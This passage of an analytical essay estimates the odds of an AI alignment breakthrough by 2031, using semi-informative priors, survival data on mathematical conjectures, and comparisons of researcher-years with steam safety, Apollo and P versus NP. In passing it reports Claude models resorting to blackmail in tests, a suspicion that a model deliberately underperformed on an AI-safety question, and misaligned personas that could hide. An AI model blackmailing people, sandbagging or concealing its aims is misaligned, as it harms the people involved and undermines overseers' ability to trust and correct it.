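| Rule | Trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next five years | Chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2031 |
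|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | One researcher-year | 10,000 | 15,937 | 61% |
| Log-uniform, up to 3.5 million researcher-years | None | – | – | 16% |
| Semi-informative, 1/100 | 4.3% rise in effort | 113 | 22.6 | 10% |
| Semi-informative, 1/300 | 4.3% rise in effort | 113 | 22.6 | 5% |
| Semi-informative, 1/1,000 | 4.3% rise in effort | 113 | 22.6 | 2% |
| Semi-informative, 1/100 | One calendar year | 25 | 5 | 4% |
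| Semi-informative, 1/300 | One calendar year | 25 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Semi-informative, 1/1,000 | One calendar year | 25 | 5 | 0.5% |

The 61% deserves very little weight, because it inherits the excessive optimism of Laplace's rule.

The log-uniform estimate is more sensible, but it makes the strong assumption that a breakthrough is certain by the time cumulative effort reaches 3.5 million researcher-years, which at 21% growth would be in about 2057. Raising this limit tenfold, to 35 million, lowers the five-year chance from 16% to 12%. The starting total matters less, since using 4,200 researcher-years so far instead of 10,000 lowers the chance only to 14%.

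The semi-informative rows based on effort don't depend on the total. The formula uses only the number of percentage rises, so the estimates would be the same for a true total of 5,000 or 20,000, given the same start date and growth. The complaints about McAleese's count therefore matter here only if including the people he missed would change the growth rate.

The rows based on calendar years are harder to defend for alignment because they treat 2002, when a handful of people worked on the problem, as equal to 2026, when well over a thousand did. They are useful mainly as a lower estimate for someone who thinks extra researchers add almost nothing.

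### Which input matters most

The first-trial probability affects the estimate most. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increases the estimate nearly fivefold when trials are measured in effort, and eightfold when they are measured in calendar years. Davidson also found that this input had the largest effect for AGI, and he considers it the hardest to pin down. The choice between effort and calendar years has the next largest effect, changing the estimate by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.

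The remaining inputs do less. Starting from the 5.2% that 1/300 gives with effort as the trial:

- expecting typical growth of 8.6% instead of 4.3% lowers it to 3.1%;
- using half a virtual success instead of one lowers it to 4.0%;
- assuming that the field has grown and will grow at 32% a year instead of 21% raises it to 6.6%.

The 25 years of failure lower the estimate only slightly when the first-trial probability is small. If alignment research had only just begun, with the same growth ahead of it, a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 would give a 2.2% chance of a breakthrough over the first five years. After 25 years of failure, the chance is 2.0%. With 1/300 it falls from 7.0% to 5.2%, and with 1/100 from 19% to 10%. The record of failure is a good reason to reject very optimistic estimates, but anyone who thinks the chance is 2% must have thought the problem was very hard to begin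 with.

Davidson chose his range for AGI, which is a different goal from alignment. He admits that his judgements might not change if the goal were slightly easier or harder. The same is true of judgements about alignment. An easier way to make safety cases should get a higher first-trial probability than a training method that works at every scale, but reference classes are unlikely to settle how much higher.

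The framework also leaves out what people know about the state of the research. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If that is a share of the total effort required, growth of 21% a year would complete the work in 8 to 12 years, outside the five-year window. Davidson deliberately excludes such judgements but suggests a simple way to include a weaker one. A forecaster who is sure that no breakthrough will come in the next year or two can count those years as failures in advance. In the reference case with 1/300, each year she rules out lowers the 5.2% estimate by about one percentage point.

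### When to start counting

The count should start when failure to find a breakthrough becomes informative. For alignment, an early choice is 2001, just after the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in McAleese's list. A later choice is 2016, by which time the list includes OpenAI and several university groups. A forecaster might even choose 2022, arguing that earlier researchers had no systems much like today's to work on.

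| First-trial probability | Start in 2001 | Start in 2016 | Start in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, calendar years (Laplace) | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| 1/100, effort | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| 1/300, effort | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 1/1,000, effort | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The start date makes a large difference only if the forecaster starts with a high first-trial probability, because the failures that a later date excludes would have lowered a high estimate much more than a low one. Davidson's highest estimates for AGI likewise combine a high first-trial probability with a late start. This combination is risky because a forecaster who restarts the count whenever the technology changes can stay optimistic indefinitely.

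Starting the count earlier lowers Davidson's estimate for 2036, but much less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would make the search for AGI 7,000 years old. Counting each of those years equally cuts the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so when Davidson weights the years by progress, everything before 1956 amounts to only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate is then 3.1%.

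Percentage rises in effort have the opposite problem, because they give a tiny field's early years a lot of weight. Growth of 21% a year for 25 years multiplies cumulative effort by 117, so the reference case implies that about 85 researcher-years of work had been done before the count began, which is probably too many. If only one had been done, growth from 1 to 85 researcher-years would add 106 failed trials, nearly doubling the total. The estimates would then fall from 10% to 7% for 1/100, from 5.2% to 4.2% for 1/300, and hardly at all for 1/1,000.

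### If no breakthrough exists

All the figures so far assume that a breakthrough is possible. Davidson gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible in his central estimate and 20% in his lowest one. He thinks these weights should be small because humans show that general intelligence can exist. Alignment has no equally clear example of a weaker agent reliably controlling the aims of a much stronger one, so 20% seems a reasonable initial weight for a breakthrough being impossible. The weight should be higher for more demanding definitions of a breakthrough.

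If the first-trial probability is 1/300, a solvable problem had a 73% chance of remaining unsolved after the 113 trials so far, so the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 26%. Allowing for impossibility lowers the five-year chance of a breakthrough from 5.2% to 3.9%. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight rises to 35% and the chance falls from 10% to 6%. For 1/1,000, the chance falls from 2.0% to 1.6%.

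Very optimistic priors do much worse, because the sooner a forecaster expected success, the more strongly continued failure suggests that the problem is impossible. Under Laplace's rule with one researcher-year as a trial, a solvable problem had a 1 in 10,001 chance of remaining unsolved this long. A forecaster who initially gave a 20% probability to impossibility should now be 99.96% sure of it, and her estimate for the next five years falls from 61% to about 1 in 4,000. Davidson found a smaller effect of this kind for AGI. With a 20% probability on impossibility, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowered his estimate for 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%.

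A forecaster who can't decide between first-trial probabilities can apply the same reasoning by giving each one some weight, then shifting weight towards those that made the failures more likely. If she starts with equal weight on 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1,000, she should now put 22%, 35% and 43% on them, which gives a five-year chance of 4.8%. If she also starts with a 20% chance that a breakthrough is impossible, the five-year chance is 3.5%.

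### If one breakthrough is not enough

Aligning advanced AI might take two or more separate ideas. In the earlier examples, this requirement sharply reduced the chance of success, but those examples assumed that nobody had found any of the ideas yet.

Davidson gives each requirement its own semi-informative prior and assumes the requirements are independent. He keeps the chance of complete success within 100 years fixed, because the technologies in his reference classes probably needed several advances too. A single achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/300 has a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years. Two achievements have the same chance of both arriving if each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100, as do ten if each has about 1/17. The chance of finishing in any given year then starts very low, rises as requirements are met, and exceeds that of the single-achievement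 model after 25 to 50 years. For AGI by 2036, this raised his estimate from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

In the alignment reference case, two requirements at 1/100 each give a 7.0% chance of having both by the end of 2031, compared with 5.2% for a single requirement at 1/300. The 7.0% figure is right for somebody who knows only that the whole problem remains unsolved, since one of the two ideas may already exist. The chance is 9.6% if she knows that exactly one exists, and 0.9% (9.6% of 9.6%) if she knows that both are missing.

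Requirements may also come in a fixed order, so that nobody can start on the second until somebody has met the first. With both still missing and 1/100 for each, the chance of meeting both within five years is about 1.0%. The second requirement gets less time, but it has no past failures to lower its probability, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Many alignment researchers would say they can see that the important ideas are missing, which favors the estimates near 1%. But those estimates depend heavily on treating the two discoveries as independent. If finding one idea raised the chance of finding the other in time to 50%, the chance of finding both would be around 5%, about the same as for a single breakthrough at 1/300.

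## How long conjectures and ambitious technologies have taken

The estimate depends heavily on the first-trial probability, which Davidson drew from four reference classes: notable mathematical conjectures, ambitious technologies that a serious field set out to build, technologies that fields are trying to build now, and developments that transformed work and society. He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they are the least informative about AGI. They may be more informative about an alignment breakthrough, which is by definition a new idea.

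### Conjectures on Wikipedia

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed each one and when, if ever, they resolved it. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) uses these dates to plot a survival curve, which shows the fraction of conjectures still open a given number of years after they were posed.

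Nobody knows how long the open conjectures will take to resolve, but leaving them out would exclude many of the longest waits. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been open.

Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 50, while two others are still open at ages 30 and 80. All four were open until age 10, when one was solved, so the estimated fraction still open after 10 years is 3/4. Only two can be included at age 50, because one was already solved and the 30-year-old conjecture has no record beyond age 30. One of those two was solved at 50, so the estimated fraction still open halves to 3/8. Somebody who looked only at the solved conjectures would report an average wait of 30 years and conclude that no conjecture stays open longer than 50.

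Bergal's curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 117 gives a 0.59% chance of a solution in any one year, which Davidson rounds to 1/170.

Several biases affect this number, and they don't all push the same way:

- People are probably more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes conjectures look easier than they are.
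- People also remember very recent solutions. Mathematicians pose more conjectures than they used to, so this probably adds mostly short waits and again makes conjectures look easier.
- Hard conjectures are more famous than easy ones, which makes conjectures look harder.
- Few conjectures are old enough to inform the far end of the curve, so the estimate there could be wrong in either direction.

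The third bias may be the largest. Some conjectures become famous only because they have gone unsolved for decades. Their early decades then count as failures, although they would not be on the list if they had been solved early.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found signs of this in a list of 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were open. The list had fewer conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades than their model predicted. When they removed all waits under 20 years, the model fitted the rest well, apart from a few very long ones. Their best estimate was a 1% chance of a solution each year, or an average wait of 100 years. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 even though both used Wikipedia, so neither is precise.

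An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture which has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. That conflicts with the rules in the earlier sections, which lower the chance after every failure. Hisano and Sornette's data can't show which is right, because three other kinds of curve fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette also point out that the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. An old conjecture may keep the same chance per year only because more people work on it each year, while the chance per person falls.

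### Lists of solved problems, and lists made in advance

In 2010 *New Scientist* forecast a roughly 50% chance of a proof by 2024 for P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The forecast used the waiting times for 18 famous problems, all of them solved. This introduces survivorship bias, because a sample of successes can't show how often people fail. Making the same mistake with Hisano and Sornette's data would mean discarding 84 of the 144 conjectures. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) has a longer list of conjectures proved since 1960, from the epsilon conjecture, which took 3 years, to the Poincaré conjecture, which took 98. That list also leaves out unsolved conjectures, so it can't provide a success rate.

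Hisano and Sornette lowered the forecast for P versus NP only to 41%, which was still too high. A 1% chance each year adds up to 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 most of those years had passed without a solution. At that rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was about 11%, or slightly more if the number of mathematicians kept growing. The problem was still unsolved when the 2024 deadline passed.

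A list of problems made in advance avoids survivorship bias because the unsolved problems stay on it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compiles the record for several such lists. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. The table stops at the end of 2025 because AI has since begun to solve problems on these lists. The last column gives the yearly chance of a problem being solved, assumed constant, that would leave the observed share unsolved. On Smale's list, 14 of 18 problems were still unsolved after 27 years, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.9% per problem.

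| List | Period | Problems | Solved | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems, with sub-questions | 1900–2025 | 28 | 12 | 1 in 220 |
| Smale's problems | 1998–2025 | 18 | 4 | 1 in 110 |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 2000–2025 | 7 | 1 | 1 in 160 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 2011–2025 | 65 | 4 | 1 in 240 |
| Ben Green's open problems | 2019–2025 | 101 | 13 | 1 in 50 |

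These rates fall on both sides of 1/170, which gives some support to Bergal's estimate. They differ by a factor of nearly five, which seems to be mostly because the compilers chose problems of different difficulty. Hilbert and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, picked landmark problems, whereas Green keeps a working list for his own area of mathematics. Some of the rates could also easily have been different. A second solved Millennium problem would have more than doubled the Millennium rate, and leaving out the nine Hilbert problems that METR classes as disputed, partial or vague raises the Hilbert rate from 1 in 220 to 1 in 125.

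The Open Problems Project is the most interesting for alignment because many of its problems ask for a method rather than a proof that some statement is true. METR doesn't know when each problem joined the list, so the table assumes that all 65 problems still unsolved at the end of 2010 were already on it. If some joined later, the true rate is a little higher. People had solved 13 others by 2010 but solved only four more in the next 15 years, as one would expect if they solved the easy problems first. Progress on multiplying large matrices faster also slowed. The best proven exponent, which measures how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices, fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024. A chance of success that falls as failures accumulate fits both records better than a constant chance.

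Much larger collections now exist, but they don't yet give usable rates. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 1,105 problems in October 2025, 685 of them as open. Some problems listed as open turn out to have old solutions that few people knew about. Bloom also warns in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how much effort people had put into them.

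*OpenFrontiers* (2026) is larger still, with 12,151 records, mostly from mathematics. Only 41 are marked "solved", because most solved problems are in a separate catalogue, and nobody has assessed the status of 46% of the records. A success rate calculated from the main records would be misleadingly close to zero, whereas survivorship bias makes success rates look too high.

### Eleven ambitious technologies

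Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to develop. By "feasible" he means that a large proportion of experts think the technology will eventually be possible, and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives these examples, with the work on DNA counted twice:

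| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Physics before the discovery of the electron, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| Strong nuclear force still unknown, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Lavoisier's definition of an element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins, 1957 | 30 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Rapid sequencing and editing of DNA, 2020 | 93 |
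| Mostly folk remedies for infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotics, 1962 | 62 |
| No controlled powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Three billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Start of electrification in the US and Britain, 1880 | End of electrification, 1960 | 80 |
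| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate.

The dates are loose, though. The spans for the internet, solar power, electrification and steam end with mass adoption, long after the technology first worked. Leaving them out lowers the median only to 69 years, and some of the remaining spans also run well past the breakthrough. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, three years into a 69-year span that starts in 1900. Some starting dates are also too late, since people had been trying to fly long before 1900.

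Some of these were also probably not goals in the relevant sense. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the standard model, because nobody knew that most of the particles in it existed. Alignment is a goal set in advance, and Davidson acknowledges that fields may succeed less often at such goals than at exploring wherever the work leads.

The list contains only successes, because Davidson chose the examples knowing that they had worked. He did not collect data on failed fields, so he corrects for them by judgement, dividing the first-trial probability by three. He thinks the bias is limited because researchers tend to abandon hopeless goals, so a field that lasts for decades probably has a feasible one, and because experts consider AGI feasible. He also allows for AGI being harder than the examples or needing several separate advances. His conservative estimate is 1/300.

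Dividing the first-trial probability of 1/100 by three halves the chance of success within a century, from 50% to 25%. This is roughly like assuming that for every success on the list, another field failed. For alignment, it matters whether the fields missing from the list were slow or were attempting the impossible. If they were slow, 1/300 is a fair summary, and the five-year chance of a breakthrough stays at 5.2%. If half of all such goals are impossible and the rest have a first-trial probability of 1/100, that chance is only 3.1% after 25 years of failure.

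Davidson also thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central aim within 100 years, so the first-trial probability should be at least 1/3,000, and probably at least 1/1,000.

### Two upper limits

The other two classes give only upper limits on the probability. One is a consistency check, since a forecaster who gives AGI some chance because a field is trying to build it should give a similar chance to other ambitious technologies that fields are trying to build. Davidson supposes that in 2020 there were ten such technologies that could transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, which is less than 1 in 200 per technology per year. The first-trial probability can be somewhat higher because it describes the chance before any failures, and he puts its limit at 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25 to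 arrive, the limit would be 1/300. He gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

The last class is developments that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two in the past 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That is one every 5,000 years, but he weights each year by its technological progress, as he did for very early start dates, and this raises the limit for a modern year to 1/130. Two cases are very few, and he accepts that perhaps neither had as much impact as AGI would.

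### Where alignment fits

Alignment is less sharply defined than a conjecture. Mathematicians agree on what would settle a conjecture and can check a proof. A disproof also counts as a solution in Hisano and Sornette's data, whereas a proof that no alignment method can work at every scale would not be a breakthrough. Both differences suggest that 1/170 is too high for alignment. On the other hand, an alignment breakthrough could take several forms, whereas a conjecture is a single statement.

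Alignment resembles a reactor or an aeroplane in that people want it to work, whether or not they fully understand it. But it fits Davidson's definition of feasible less well than AGI does, because there is no clear example showing that it can be done. A breakthrough is a smaller goal than a finished technology, though, which favours an estimate above 1/300. Alignment therefore falls between the two classes, and neither is clearly the better guide.

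The limit based on technologies people are now trying to develop applies to alignment as much as to any other ambitious goal, but the limit based on past transformations hardly applies, because a better way to align AI would not transform work by itself.

The table applies each class to the reference case.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Five-year chance, trials by effort | Five-year chance, trials by calendar year |
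|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 1/50 | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative | 1/300 | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Ambitious technologies, floor | 1/3,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Conjectures | 1/170 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Technologies now being sought | Below 1/100 | Below 9.6% | Below 3.9% |
| Past transformations | Below 1/130 | Below 8.5% | Below 3.1% |

Davidson combined his classes by judgement. For alignment, a forecaster who starts with equal weight on 1/170 from the conjectures and 1/300 from the technologies, then updates on the failures so far, gets a five-year chance of 6.2% with trials measured by effort. Dropping the conjectures lowers it to 5.2%, and dropping the technologies raises it to 7.4%. Dropping either upper limit changes nothing, since both estimates are already below 1/130. The limits matter only if the forecaster wants to use 1/50 or adopts the stricter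 limit of 1/300, which rules out the conjectures' 1/170.

Her estimate depends much more on how she reads a single class than on which classes she keeps. The list of technologies alone supports estimates from 0.7% to 12%. The lists of mathematical problems support a narrower range, from 6% at 1 in 240 to 12% at 1 in 50.

The figure for conjectures also depends on how fast mathematics was growing while people worked on them. The conversion to effort assumes growth of 4.3% a year, which Davidson considers typical of research. Hisano and Sornette used world population, which grew at about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, though they thought that rate was probably too low. If mathematics grew at 2% a year, alignment's faster growth counts for more, and the figure rises from 7.4% to 10.5%.

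Academics who reviewed Davidson's work suggested other reference classes, including very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only flying to the moon has been achieved, and it took thousands of years, although no serious field was working on it for most of that time. A forecaster who puts controlling the aims of something much more capable than oneself in this class has a reason to choose a probability of 1/3,000 or lower.

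## Alignment compared with other young fields by effort spent

A field that took 75 years to reach its goal may have had five people or five thousand working on it for most of that time. Davidson's reference classes are measured in years, and converting them to effort requires assuming that the fields grew at a typical rate. Case histories allow a more direct comparison, but few people have tried to count the work, and the available figures are rough.

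### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a diagram that alignment researchers still use to describe how hard they think alignment is. It marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Curves above the marks show how people with different views distribute their probability across these levels. Anthropic's curve peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. Olah credited the idea of distributing probability over difficulty to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

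Some commenters on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* thought the scale compared kinds of problem, with "steam engine" meaning a problem where engineers can fail and try again. Another thought it measured total effort and that a number of person-hours could crudely replace each mark.

### Putting person-years on the scale

Roger Dearnaley, who has followed alignment since 2009, used the second reading in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (March 2026), which estimates how much work each landmark took. For the steam engine he counts only safety work, because engines worked well for a long time while they still exploded and killed people.

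| Problem | Period | Person-years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Reasonably safe engines |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | Six Moon landings in seven attempts |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 | Unsolved |
| Alignment | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | Unsolved |

AI research tools produced all these figures. Dearnaley asked Anthropic's Claude Opus for the three landmark figures, and several versions of Claude and ChatGPT for the alignment figures. The alignment estimates varied widely. In searches that went beyond McAleese's count of safety researchers, Claude gave ranges of 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700 person-years, while ChatGPT gave 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000. The estimates differed mainly in how much they scaled up McAleese's figures to account for people he had missed. Dearnaley wondered whether one model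 was deliberately doing badly because the question concerned AI safety. For his final range, he took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates and added some work on the theory of how neural networks learn. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 10,000 person-years. This matches the total in the reference case but gives it little independent support, since most of the estimates started from McAleese's data.

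The landmarks look more precise than alignment only because Dearnaley reports a single estimate for each. The steam figures are inconsistent. Most of the steam total comes from boiler inspectors, whose work the table puts at 10,000–20,000 person-years, but the note beside that entry describes 500–1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which would be 22,500–67,500 person-years.

The figures also mix different kinds of work. NASA's lunar programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and most of them built things or supported those who did. McAleese's count for alignment includes almost nobody in such roles. Excluding inspectors, steam engine safety took only 2,600–9,500 person-years, a total that alignment has probably already passed.

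Dearnaley guesses that solving P versus NP will take 6,000–60,000 person-years in all, about the same range as steam engine safety. He concludes that the scale measures quantity only up to Apollo. Beyond that, it measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which is hard to produce by adding money and staff.

AI is also making progress toward resolving P versus NP. Dearnaley mentioned one approach that researchers found hopeful, which was to show that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant, a closely related quantity. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this on 23 November 2026. Two days later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof that P and NP differ "is not far." He also reported OpenAI's proof that the exponent of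 matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, after people had barely lowered the known upper bound since 1990. P versus NP itself was still open in early December, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* If AI settles it soon, we will never know how many person-years humans would have needed.

### Where alignment falls

Dearnaley compares alignment with the state of each older field after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers understood in outline what they needed to do but had 75–88% of the detailed work left. It reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the work was nearly finished. Few people in alignment would say that of their own field, so he thinks alignment is probably harder.

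Rocketry reached 10,000 person-years around 1950 and 27,000 around 1954. In 1954 the American Redstone missile could fly 200 miles, and most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. The landing happened 15 years later, because the US government expanded the programme enormously. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954, partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI. This is weak evidence, because investors may be confident that companies can build AGI but not have thought much about control.

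He therefore places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo, unless it needs at least one major change in how people think about it. This fits his guess that the work is 10–20% done. If the 10,000 person-years so far are 10–20% of the total, the total is 50,000–100,000, about a quarter of the way from the steam engine to Apollo on a logarithmic scale. He calls the guess a gut feeling, and the 20% applies only if we leave out routine, detailed work. But he is sure that the field isn't 40% done, because safety work usually ends with a long effort to reduce the remaining chances of failure.

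Dearnaley says that putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP requires believing that most current work won't help control superintelligence and that success needs an abstract advance hardly anybody is pursuing. He doubts this, partly because he thinks simple methods can motivate very intelligent beings. He understands how hormones such as oxytocin influence him, for example, and has never wanted to escape them. That is a reason to think simple motives can survive in a mind that understands them, but evolution had already given him those motives. Developers still have to find a reliable way to give an AI the right motives, and he agrees that testing whether they had succeeded would be dangerous.

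In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that alignment would be no harder than developing the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect. He would expect them to succeed in that case, but he has not ruled out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. Two things could make it much harder than the steam engine. Once an AI does work too complex for people to check, developers no longer have correct answers to train it on. They also need it to behave well for the right reasons, because otherwise its good behaviour may not carry over to situations they can't check.

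In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which training could produce a misaligned AI and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- 5–10% for the initial training on text, if developers simply made it large enough;
- 10–15% for later training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona, meaning one of the characters that a model can adopt;
- 20–25% for extensive training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company.

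He has since lowered the first to 1–5%, but it was always the one that worried him least. On the second, he thinks the Claude models that resorted to blackmail in tests were imitating AIs from fiction. He expects more capable models to draw instead on their own idea of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned persona of that kind could hide much better. The third has hardly come up yet.

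So good results to date barely help to choose between the steam engine and Apollo as guides to how hard alignment is. Suppose a forecaster gives the two equal weight, and thinks that today's results had a 95% chance of occurring if alignment is as easy as the steam engine and an 80% chance if it is as hard as Apollo. Her probability for the steam engine should rise only from 50% to 54%.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even that level of difficulty could be too much. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam machines had never needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Engineers could learn from such accidents, but a comparable oversight in the first superintelligence might leave nobody able to fix it. One commenter answers that developers will train many slightly weaker systems first, so the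 last step may not be very different from the ones before. Either way, the same number of person-years may not produce the same progress in both fields, because steam engineers learned much of what they knew from explosions and alignment researchers have to learn as much as they can without the worst failures.

### Four sciences that found a unifying idea

The landmarks on Olah's scale are finished projects or single problems. An alignment breakthrough might look more like a young science finding the idea that organises it. The table gives four very different examples. Dearnaley's estimate for thermodynamics covers 1820 to 1880, so it includes some work done after the idea was found. The other estimates are guesses based on how many people seem to have worked on each question, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

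| Field | Starting point | Unifying idea | Years | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | First and second laws, 1850 | 26 | 500–1,200 |
| Plate tectonics | Wegener's theory of continental drift, 1912 | Rigid moving plates, 1967 | 55 | 5,000 |
| Molecular biology | The Rockefeller Foundation names the field, 1938 | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 15 | 2,000 |
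| Public-key cryptography | James Ellis starts on the problem, 1969 | First practical scheme, 1973 | 4 | 20 |

Few people expected the laws of thermodynamics. Most physicists thought heat was a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, and they largely ignored Carnot's book for its first ten years. James Joule measured how much work produces a given amount of heat, but even William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took several years to accept that heat and work could turn into each other. The new science helped engineers design efficient engines, but it didn't make boilers easy to keep safe. In 1865, fifteen years after Rudolf Clausius stated the two laws, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. American engineers didn't publish a national boiler code until 1915. By Dearnaley's figures, thermodynamics accounted for about 4% of all the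 work on steam engine safety.

Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected Alfred Wegener's claim that the continents had moved, because he couldn't explain what moved them. As late as 1963, two journals turned down a paper in which Lawrence Morley correctly explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor as a record of the floor spreading. Within five years most specialists had accepted plate tectonics. The estimate of 5,000 researcher-years assumes about 20 people a year before 1945 and 200 a year afterwards. It leaves out much of what led to that acceptance, including ship surveys and a worldwide network of seismographs that the US government paid for to detect nuclear tests.

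Many insiders in molecular biology expected an important discovery, but they were often wrong about what it would be. Most biochemists thought genes were made of protein. Some physicists who had moved into biology hoped to find new laws of physics. By early 1953 several groups were racing to find the structure of DNA, which ordinary chemistry turned out to explain. The discovery helped make some things much cheaper, such as human insulin, which bacteria have produced since the early 1980s. Curing genetic diseases has been slow and expensive. Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to an abnormal molecule in 1949. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it in 2023, and it costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States.

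Public-key cryptography is the best example of a breakthrough that took little effort. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, and governments spent heavily on couriers to deliver keys. Almost every specialist assumed that a shared key was necessary. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that it might not be, and his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical scheme in a single evening in 1973. GCHQ kept the scheme secret and made little use of it. Ralph Merkle, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later developed the idea independently in the United States, where a reviewer rejected Merkle's paper as outside mainstream thinking about cryptography.

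Their work let people share keys with almost no effort. But it didn't make computers secure, because attackers usually find a way around the encryption, and the mathematics behind it could still fail. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), unreleased Claude models found a faster attack on problems underlying some of the newest public-key systems. The attack has no practical effect on systems in use, but it made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics.

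The figure of 20 researcher-years counts only people who were looking for a way to do without shared keys. Counting every professional cryptographer since 1945 would raise it to many thousands. Alignment's figure of 10,000 researcher-years is similarly ambiguous. If a breakthrough needs an idea that most of the field thinks is impossible or isn't looking for, only a few of those years were spent trying to find it.

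Earthquake prediction has gone much longer without a breakthrough. John Milne and others founded the first seismological society in Japan in 1880, and researchers have probably spent around 20,000 person-years on the problem, assuming a few hundred people a year since the 1960s. Plate tectonics explained where most large earthquakes happen but not how to tell when the next one will come. In the 1980s scientists thought they could predict the next one at Parkfield, California, where moderate earthquakes had come about every 22 years since 1857. They gave a 95% chance of another by 1993 and installed instruments around the fault. It came in 2004, without any clear warning in the data.

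### Precautions and discoveries

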